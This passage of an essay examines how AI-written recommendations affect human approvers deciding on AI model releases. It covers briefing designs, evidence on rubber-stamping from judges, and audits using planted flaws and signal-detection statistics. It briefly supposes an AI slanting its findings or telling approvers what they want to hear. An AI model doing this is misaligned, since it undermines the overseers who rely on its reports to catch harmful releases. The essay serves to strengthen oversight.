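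A calculation by Cohen and colleagues is more encouraging. They replaced people's answers to the visual puzzles with the AI's whenever the AI clearly favored one answer, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. But they did this after the experiment, and the calculation gave the human no role in those cases.

The biggest practical difficulty is getting the AI to identify hard cases. The sepsis system's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original clinicians' decisions across 6,928 patients, but that advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. An AI may confidently estimate the risk of a release at 1% because it has misinterpreted something new about the model. A company that uses this rule should therefore require the AI to withhold a recommendation when the evidence is unfamiliar, as well as when the risk is close to the threshold.

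If the AI withholds its recommendation in unclear cases, it saves the approver time only in clear ones, which may be rare for frontier models. It would also offer recommendations mostly when the approver needs them least. An approver who is accountable for a release should still receive the risk estimate, even if the AI withholds its recommendation.

### Recommending a halt or nothing

A company that fears harmful releases may let its AI recommend "halt" but never "proceed", so that the AI can't talk anyone into a release. But approvers will also draw conclusions when it makes no recommendation.

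Suppose 100 of 1,000 models would cause serious harm if released. The AI recommends halting 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 safe ones, and says nothing about the other 830. Of those 830, 20 (2.4%) are harmful. An approver who halts any model with more than a 5% risk of serious harm, and has no other information, would have halted all 1,000 without the AI, because each had a 10% risk. The same approver will now release the 830. The AI's silence therefore works as a recommendation to proceed, and the approver is right to treat it as one if the AI is this accurate. If the AI had identified only 50 of the harmful models, 50 of the remaining 860 (5.8%) would be harmful, and the approver should halt them all.

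Approvers will rarely know how many harmful models their AI catches. If a briefing makes no recommendation, two approvers at the same company might also interpret that differently, one as "no problems found" and the other as "no support for release". US immigration officers may have interpreted it the second way when their tool stopped recommending releasing detainees.

Needless halts are the other risk. In the example, 90 of the AI's 170 halt recommendations are mistaken. The sepsis experiment suggests that people find such warnings hard to ignore. When the AI's list of treatments to avoid was poor, physicians chose treatments on it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice, so they passed up some good treatments. Many also complained that they would rather know what to do than what not to do. People are often blamed more for defying cautious advice than for defying risky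 advice, so they may also leave a mistaken "halt" unchallenged.

This format takes almost no time when the AI raises no objection and a great deal when it does, because somebody has to investigate. A company can reduce the ambiguity of silence by having the AI state what it checked, such as "I read all 48 logs and found no reason to halt. I did not examine the security of the servers." The company should also test the AI on past models that proved safe, to see how many it would have halted.

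### Naming what would reverse the recommendation

A recommendation can include the findings that would change it. In the invented case, the AI might write: "Proceed. I would recommend a halt if either failure recurred in a rerun." The approver then knows which facts the recommendation depends on and can ask for the rerun.

No experiment here tested such conditions directly. The closest is *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking study in which 208 people judged whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. They could open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on. Some also received an explanation of the verdict, and others received an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain.

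People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Most people (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that placed the evidence behind links to other websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Approvers may be more willing to read a log if it opens inside the briefing.

The explanations of certainty made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong. About 56% of people with either type of explanation opened every evidence document, compared with 83% of people without an explanation. A list of reversal conditions could also lead approvers to open less of the evidence if they read it as a summary of everything that matters.

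Written reasons can still help when readers can check the logic themselves. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from a law school admission test, along with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer were 48.5% accurate, while those who also saw its reasons reached 72.5% and corrected more of its mistakes. In the visual puzzles, reasons didn't improve accuracy, though they made people more confident. A reversal condition should therefore be something the approver can check, such as a test result, rather than "if new risks emerged".

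A condition for approval also needs to specify how many sessions to rerun. If a fault occurs in one long session out of ten, a rerun of ten sessions has a 35% chance of missing it, and a rerun of thirty has a 4% chance. If the AI asks for only one clean rerun, a flawed model will probably pass. Writing conditions adds only a few lines to the briefing, but carrying out the tests may delay the release by days.

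### The invented release as a one-page briefing

On the page below, the recommendation stays sealed until the approver, Keller, has made an early decision. The page also uses the reversal conditions. The test details are invented.

> **Release briefing, version 3**
>
> **Part A: findings**
>
> The approver must decide whether to release the model to all customers, release it to 500 customers under monitoring, or halt the release.
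>
> The model passed 46 of 48 safety tests. Both failures came after more than three hours of continuous use. The model failed two of the seven tests that ran that long and none of the 41 shorter ones.
>
> Nobody knows what caused either failure or whether they share a cause. The testers did not finish a related test. Customers of the current model exceed three hours in about 3% of sessions, but they may use the new model differently.
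>
> Under monitoring, staff can withdraw the model within an hour. Nobody has tested whether monitoring would detect this type of failure.
>
> This page links to all 48 test logs. J. Marsh checked the figures and the list of failed tests.
>
> **Part B: sealed until the approver completes step 3**
>
> The AI recommends releasing the model to all customers. It puts the chance of serious harm at 4%, mainly because long sessions are rare. The strongest reason against release is the failure rate in long tests.
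>
> The AI would recommend a halt instead if the model failed again in 30 further long sessions, or if more than 10% of customer sessions were likely to exceed three hours.

Part A leaves out the AI's 4% estimate because seeing it early could anchor Keller as easily as an early verdict. It also leaves out the company's 5% limit, which Keller knows and which isn't needed to describe the evidence. It puts the two failures next to the number of long tests because "46 of 48" alone would hide the pattern.

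| Step | What happens | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marsh checks the briefing and locks both parts | The version, the AI's instructions and the time |
| 2 | Keller reads Part A, the logs of both failures and five other logs picked at random | Which logs Keller opened |
| 3 | Keller makes a provisional decision | A probability of serious harm for each form of release, the decision, the main reason and any missing information that could change it |
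| 4 | Part B opens | The time |
| 5 | Keller answers the AI's main argument and makes a final decision | The new probabilities, the answer, the decision and the reason for any change |
| 6 | If the AI recommends a halt and Keller still wants a release, a second approver reads Part A alone and decides | The second approver's probabilities and decision, made before seeing Part B or Keller's answers |

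The question about missing information in step 3 resembles a prompt used in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026). The assistant in that study gave people neutral summaries of their own notes and asked about their priorities or what they still needed to know. People decided more accurately with the assistant than without it, but the experiments can't separate the effect of the question from that of the summaries. Step 5 requires an answer to the AI's argument to try to keep Keller from ignoring it, but this approach is untested.

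Step 6 brings in a second person only when sticking to a first answer could lead to a harmful release, and the release goes ahead only if both approvers want it. If Keller is more cautious than the AI, Keller's decision stands, because Berger and colleagues' results suggest that a second person would side with a mistaken AI about half the time. As a result, some releases will still be halted needlessly. In the invented case, the AI recommends general release and Keller chooses to release only to the 500 customers, so the process ends at step 5.

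## How to tell whether approvers are rubber-stamping

If Keller agreed with the AI ten times out of ten, the record would look the same whether the AI gave good advice or Keller signed without reading. The AI may also have learned Keller's preferences and be recommending what Keller was going to do anyway.

Agreement can also be high by chance when nearly every answer is the same. If an AI recommends "proceed" for 95% of models and an approver independently releases 95% of models, they will still agree in about 90% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

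### Judges and probation officers

Courts have had this problem for decades. After a conviction in the United States, a probation officer often investigates the defendant and writes the judge a report, which usually ends with a recommended sentence. One option is probation, which lets the defendant stay in the community under supervision. *Some Factors in Sentencing Policy* (Carter and Wilkins, 1967) reported that federal judges granted probation to 94.1% of the 6,868 defendants for whom officers recommended it in the 1964 fiscal year. In California's state courts, the figure was between 95.6% and 97.3% every year from 1959 to 1965.

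Judges disagreed with probation officers more often when the officers advised against probation, granting it anyway in 19.7% of 7,691 federal cases. The combined agreement rate for both kinds of advice, about 87%, hides this difference. A company should therefore report separately how often approvers agree with "proceed" and with "halt" recommendations.

Carter and Wilkins considered four explanations for why judges and officers agreed. Judges may have trusted the officers, many cases may have been obvious, both may have cared about the same facts, and officers may have written what they expected the judge to want. In 500 cases from northern California, the characteristics that best predicted an officer's recommendation, such as a prior record, also best predicted the judge's sentence. The two rankings of characteristics had a correlation of 0.90. This doesn't establish that judges and officers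 thought alike, because judges who copied every recommendation would produce the same result.

To see whether officers were guessing what each judge wanted, Carter and Wilkins compared the advice that nine judges in the same district received. Officers recommended probation in 52% to 73% of cases, depending on the judge, and the variation was not statistically significant. The officers varied much more, with one recommending probation in 40% of cases and another in 89%. Yet the judges granted probation in 97.2% of the cases where officers recommended it. Judges deciding independently would presumably have rejected more of the lenient officers' recommendations, so Carter and Wilkins concluded that judges were mostly following the advice.

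That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Officers covered different areas, so the lenient ones may have had more suitable defendants. Some officers also made fewer than 20 recommendations. A company can make a more reliable comparison by randomly assigning briefings to two AI authors, one of which recommends halting more often. If approvers agree with both equally often, they are probably following whichever recommendation they get.

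Later studies found widely varying agreement rates. Campbell, McCoy and Osigweh, in the journal Federal Probation (1990), list rates including 86% in New Zealand, about 80% in western Canada and 42.9% in Montreal. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either, since Montreal's judges may have been rejecting sound advice. Officers there increasingly stopped making recommendations.

The direction of disagreement can also change. Judges in the 1960s tended to be more lenient than probation officers. *Probation Officers' Recommendations and Final Sentencing Outcomes* (Freiburger and Hilinski, 2011) again found high agreement, but judges who departed from the recommendation mostly chose a harsher sentence.

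Sometimes an earlier commitment effectively decides the outcome, rather than the adviser or the judge. The Federal Probation article notes that judges often give great weight to a plea agreement, which prosecutors and defendants reach before sentencing. A launch date that a company has already promised to customers could similarly shape both the AI's instructions and the approver's decision.

### Minutes spent reading

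Time logs seem like an easy way to detect rubber-stamping. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed about 33,500 search warrant applications in Utah, where an electronic system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. Judges approved 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and a tenth of approvals took less than a minute.

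Many judges could not have read the whole application in that time, even at 650 words a minute. An average adult reads about 238 words a minute, or roughly 700 in three minutes. Judges also took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny an application, but only 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve one. De Figueiredo and colleagues think this fits judges who expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

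The researchers also acknowledge that they don't know how many applications deserved approval. Police officers learn what judges require, so most applications may be sound. The Utah Judiciary disputes the data and puts the average review at about 12 minutes, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). That average is compatible with a three-minute median because a few very long reviews can raise an average. In the study's data, the average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme values.

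A log of when approvers open and sign briefings can show that someone didn't read one, but it can't confirm that they did. An approver who signs a 2,500-word briefing three minutes after opening it almost certainly hasn't read it carefully, but one who leaves it open for two hours may have been doing something else. To learn more, the company has to change what approvers see or ask them to show what they understood.

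### Hiding the recommendation at random

The simplest experiment is to withhold the recommendation from a randomly chosen share of cases and compare the decisions. Hine, McWilliams and Pease did this in 1978 with 108 English magistrates, as the Federal Probation article describes. Forty-six of them sentenced 12 sample cases using reports without a recommendation, while another group had reports with one, and the recommendations affected the sentences.

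In a company, someone outside the launch team should draw lots, after Marsh has locked the briefing, to decide whether the approver sees the AI's recommendation. Suppose approvers make the decision the AI favours in 96% of cases when they see its recommendation and in 80% when they don't. Seeing the recommendation then accounts for about 16 percentage points of the agreement. If the rate is 96% in both groups, the approvers are reaching the AI's answer without being told it.

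Comparing decisions made with and without a recommendation doesn't show whether approvers are deciding well. An approver who signs everything will sign either way, so the experiment would show no effect. It would also show none if the AI had slanted its findings enough to make a recommendation unnecessary. If the recommendation does change decisions, the company can't tell from this comparison whether they got better or worse.

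If approvers make a provisional decision before opening the recommendation, the company can already compare the two. But approvers may put less thought into that decision if they know they will see a recommendation afterward, so it is still worth leaving the recommendation out entirely in some cases. When those cases are real decisions, a second person should read the hidden recommendation before a release takes effect and reopen the case if the AI found a reason to halt that the approver missed.

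### Planting a flaw

A company can test whether approvers would catch a bad recommendation by giving them one. The audit team writes a briefing for a model with a known flaw and ends it with "proceed". For example, the briefing might report that the model passed all seven long tests, when the testers actually stopped one of them after twenty minutes. An approver who opens the log of that test can see the problem.

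Two experts who have read all the evidence should independently agree that a planted flaw justifies a halt, and a person should be able to find it in the time approvers normally get. The audit also needs sound briefings, because an approver who halted everything would catch every flaw. Some of these sound briefings should wrongly recommend a halt, to test whether approvers follow the AI in that direction too.

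This is the only one of the four tests that directly measures how often approvers catch wrong recommendations, but it covers only the kinds of flaw the audit team thought of. If the team and the AI author overlook the same kind of flaw, approvers may do well in the audit and still miss an important flaw of that kind in a real briefing.

Deceiving approvers is easier to justify if they have agreed to it. The company can tell them at the start of the year that some briefings will be simulated, without saying which, and explain each simulation soon after they decide. It should not dismiss or demote anyone over the results. Otherwise approvers will protect themselves by halting anything doubtful, and the audit will not measure how they normally review briefings.

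Nobody should plant a false finding in a real release decision. If the approver missed it, the company would have to step in to stop a release based on false evidence, and if the approver caught it, the company would have delayed a real product to run a test. Simulated briefings also have to stay out of the archive that later approvers and AI authors use.

A more serious danger is that an approver will read about a real failure and assume it's a drill. Approvers should therefore have to treat every briefing as real until someone tells them otherwise. An approver who suspects a drill can write that down, and the audit team can use these notes to judge how convincing its test briefings are.

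### Asking for the strongest contrary finding

A much easier test is to ask approvers to write down the strongest finding against their decision. In the invented case, a good answer from someone who wants to release the model would be "It failed two of the seven tests that lasted more than three hours." "Two tests failed" is weaker because it leaves out that both failures came in long tests. "There are always some risks" suggests that the approver may not have read the briefing.

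The sign-off record should ask approvers for the strongest objection. This question works for every decision, including the few major ones each year. Approvers should answer before they see the AI's account of the strongest objection, or they can copy it. Someone who knows the evidence should then grade the answers without knowing what the approver decided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends asking for written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements.

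A good answer shows that the approver found the main problem, but not that the problem could have changed their decision. Some approvers may describe every problem accurately and still approve every time because they trust the AI. Comparing their answers with their decisions on planted flaws would reveal this. An approver who names the flaw and still releases the model needs a different remedy from one who never noticed it.

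### Scoring overrides against what happened later

A company can also check whether its approvers were right to override the AI. Campbell and colleagues tried this with 329 criminal cases from Iowa. Officials had recommended prison or jail for 130 repeat offenders, but judges put 57 of them on probation. By the time of the study, 15 of the 57 had committed new offences or broken the conditions of their release, 22 had finished successfully, and the rest were still under supervision. The final failure rate could therefore have been from 26% to 61%.

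Even a final figure would have left out the 73 offenders whom judges locked up. Similarly, a company never sees how a halted model would have behaved after release, but it can learn part of this by continuing to test the model.

Comparing overrides with other decisions can also mislead. Carter and Wilkins cite a study of 11,638 Californians on probation. Courts later revoked probation for 27.1% of those whom officers had recommended for it and 36.7% of those who got it against officers' advice. The advice seems to have been informative, but officers may also have been stricter with people they had wanted in prison. Similarly, staff may watch a model more closely if the approver released it against the AI's advice, and so find more problems with it.

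The small number of decisions is an even bigger obstacle for frontier models. If an approver overrides "halt" ten times and each release has a 7% chance of causing serious harm, all ten will be harmless 48% of the time. Even if the chance is 20%, all ten will be harmless 11% of the time. Researchers could study outcomes across thousands of bail decisions, but a company with ten overrides can learn more by asking whether the approver had a good reason for each one at the time.

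### An audit with 100 decisions

Suppose a company audits its approvers by having them decide on 50 briefings without a recommendation and 50 that end with "proceed". Each set has 25 flawed and 25 sound briefings. The company assigns briefings to the two sets at random, and no approver sees the same briefing twice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, and the same approach works here. Halting on a flawed briefing counts as a hit, and halting on a sound one counts as a false alarm.

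| What approvers saw | Flawed briefings halted | Sound briefings halted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 1.68 | 0 |
| "Proceed" | 15 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 1.66 | 0.58 |

The approvers' d′, which measures how well they tell flawed cases from sound ones, barely changes. They still seem to be reading the briefings, because people who signed without reading would halt flawed and sound cases equally often and have a d′ of about zero. But c has risen, which means they need more evidence before they halt. They now release ten flawed models instead of five, although their overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 76%.

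Whether this is bad depends on how common flawed models are outside the audit. If 100 of 1,000 real models are flawed, then at these rates the recommendation leads to 20 more flawed releases and 108 fewer needless halts. It does more harm than good if a flawed release is more than 5.4 times as bad as a needless halt. If only 20 in 1,000 are flawed, it leads to 4 more flawed releases and about 118 fewer needless halts, so it does more harm than good only if a flawed release is more than about 29 times as bad.

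A second explanation for the same results is more worrying. Suppose approvers sign a quarter of the "proceed" briefings unread and judge the rest exactly as before. They would then halt 15 flawed briefings, as in the table, and about 4 sound ones instead of 2. With 25 briefings of each kind, that difference could easily be chance. The company would have to check reading times and the contrary findings approvers wrote down to tell whether approvers had become a little less cautious about everything or had stopped reading some of the briefings.

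### How much 100 decisions can show

The share of flawed cases that approvers catch falls from 80% to 60%. The standard error of this 20-point difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2/25 + 0.6 × 0.4/25) = 0.126

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly −5 to 45 points. The recommendation could therefore have halved the catch rate or slightly improved it. The interval for the change in d′ runs from a fall of about 1.2 to a rise of about 1.2, which is too wide to conclude that approvers discriminate as well as before.

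If the true fall were 20 points, an audit of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the company would need about 80 flawed briefings and as many sound ones per condition, or about 320 decisions in total. Even this may be too few if a handful of people make all the decisions, because one unusually careless approver can shift the result.

At six major releases a year, a company would need 53 years to make 320 real decisions, and it would rarely know which models were flawed. It therefore has to use simulated cases, or routine approvals such as small updates to existing models. At an hour per case, eight people would each need 40 hours. Only two people at Anthropic make the final decision, so its audit would have to include deputies or other senior staff, whose habits may differ.

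### What simulations leave out

In a simulation, no customer is waiting and no competitor is about to release a similar model, so the approver loses nothing by halting. People who know an audit is under way may also read more carefully than usual. Both effects would make rubber-stamping look rarer than it is. But an executive may not bother to open the logs for an imaginary model, which would make rubber-stamping look more common than it is. A company can't tell in advance which effect will be larger.

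The mix of cases is also unrealistic. Approvers who find that half of the briefings are flawed will start to expect flaws, and may catch more of them than if only one in fifty were flawed. A more realistic mix would help, but including 80 flawed cases at that rate would take 4,000 briefings per condition. A compromise is to spread the audit over a year, so that approvers see one or two simulated briefings a week among their ordinary work.

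Old releases make good test cases because the company knows how they turned out. The audit team can give approvers only the evidence that existed before a model's launch. It should choose models that these approvers don't remember, or change the details that would identify the models.

Routine approvals have real consequences and are much more common than major releases. This makes them suitable for a test that randomly withholds recommendations, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. But approvers may sensibly spend five minutes on a small update and two days on a new frontier model. If they rubber-stamp small updates, that is a reason to look harder at how they handle major releases, but it doesn't prove that they rubber-stamp those too.

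### When to remove, delay or restore the recommendation

Before the audit begins, the company should decide how it will respond to each possible result, while nobody knows whom the result will embarrass. To learn whether delaying the recommendation helps, the company needs a third condition in which approvers see it only after making a provisional decision. This adds 160 decisions to the larger audit.

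| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Approvers catch fewer flawed cases when they see the recommendation first, but not when they see it later | Delay it |
| They catch fewer flawed cases even when they see it later, and the needless halts it prevents don't make up for this | Remove it |
| Without it, they catch no more flawed cases and halt more sound ones, or they get worse at telling the two apart | Restore it |
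| They can't tell flawed cases from sound ones with or without it | Fix something else first |

In the last case, the problem is probably the briefing, the deadline or the choice of approver. Removing the recommendation would not fix poorly designed interfaces, too little time or gaps in training, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists among the reasons people miss warning signs.

A company should require stronger evidence for changes with greater downsides. Showing approvers the recommendation only after they record a provisional decision adds a few minutes to each approval, so a company could reasonably make that change after the 100-decision audit, even though the interval includes zero. Removing the recommendation deprives approvers of whatever the AI detected, and restoring it may bring back a bias towards release, so a company should run the larger audit before doing either.

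The audit's results may no longer hold once the company switches to a new AI author or rewrites the AI's instructions. Repeating the full audit after each change would be impractical, but planting a dozen flaws would reveal a sharp drop in the share that approvers catch. If they normally catch 80% of such flaws, they would catch six or fewer out of twelve only about 2% of the time.
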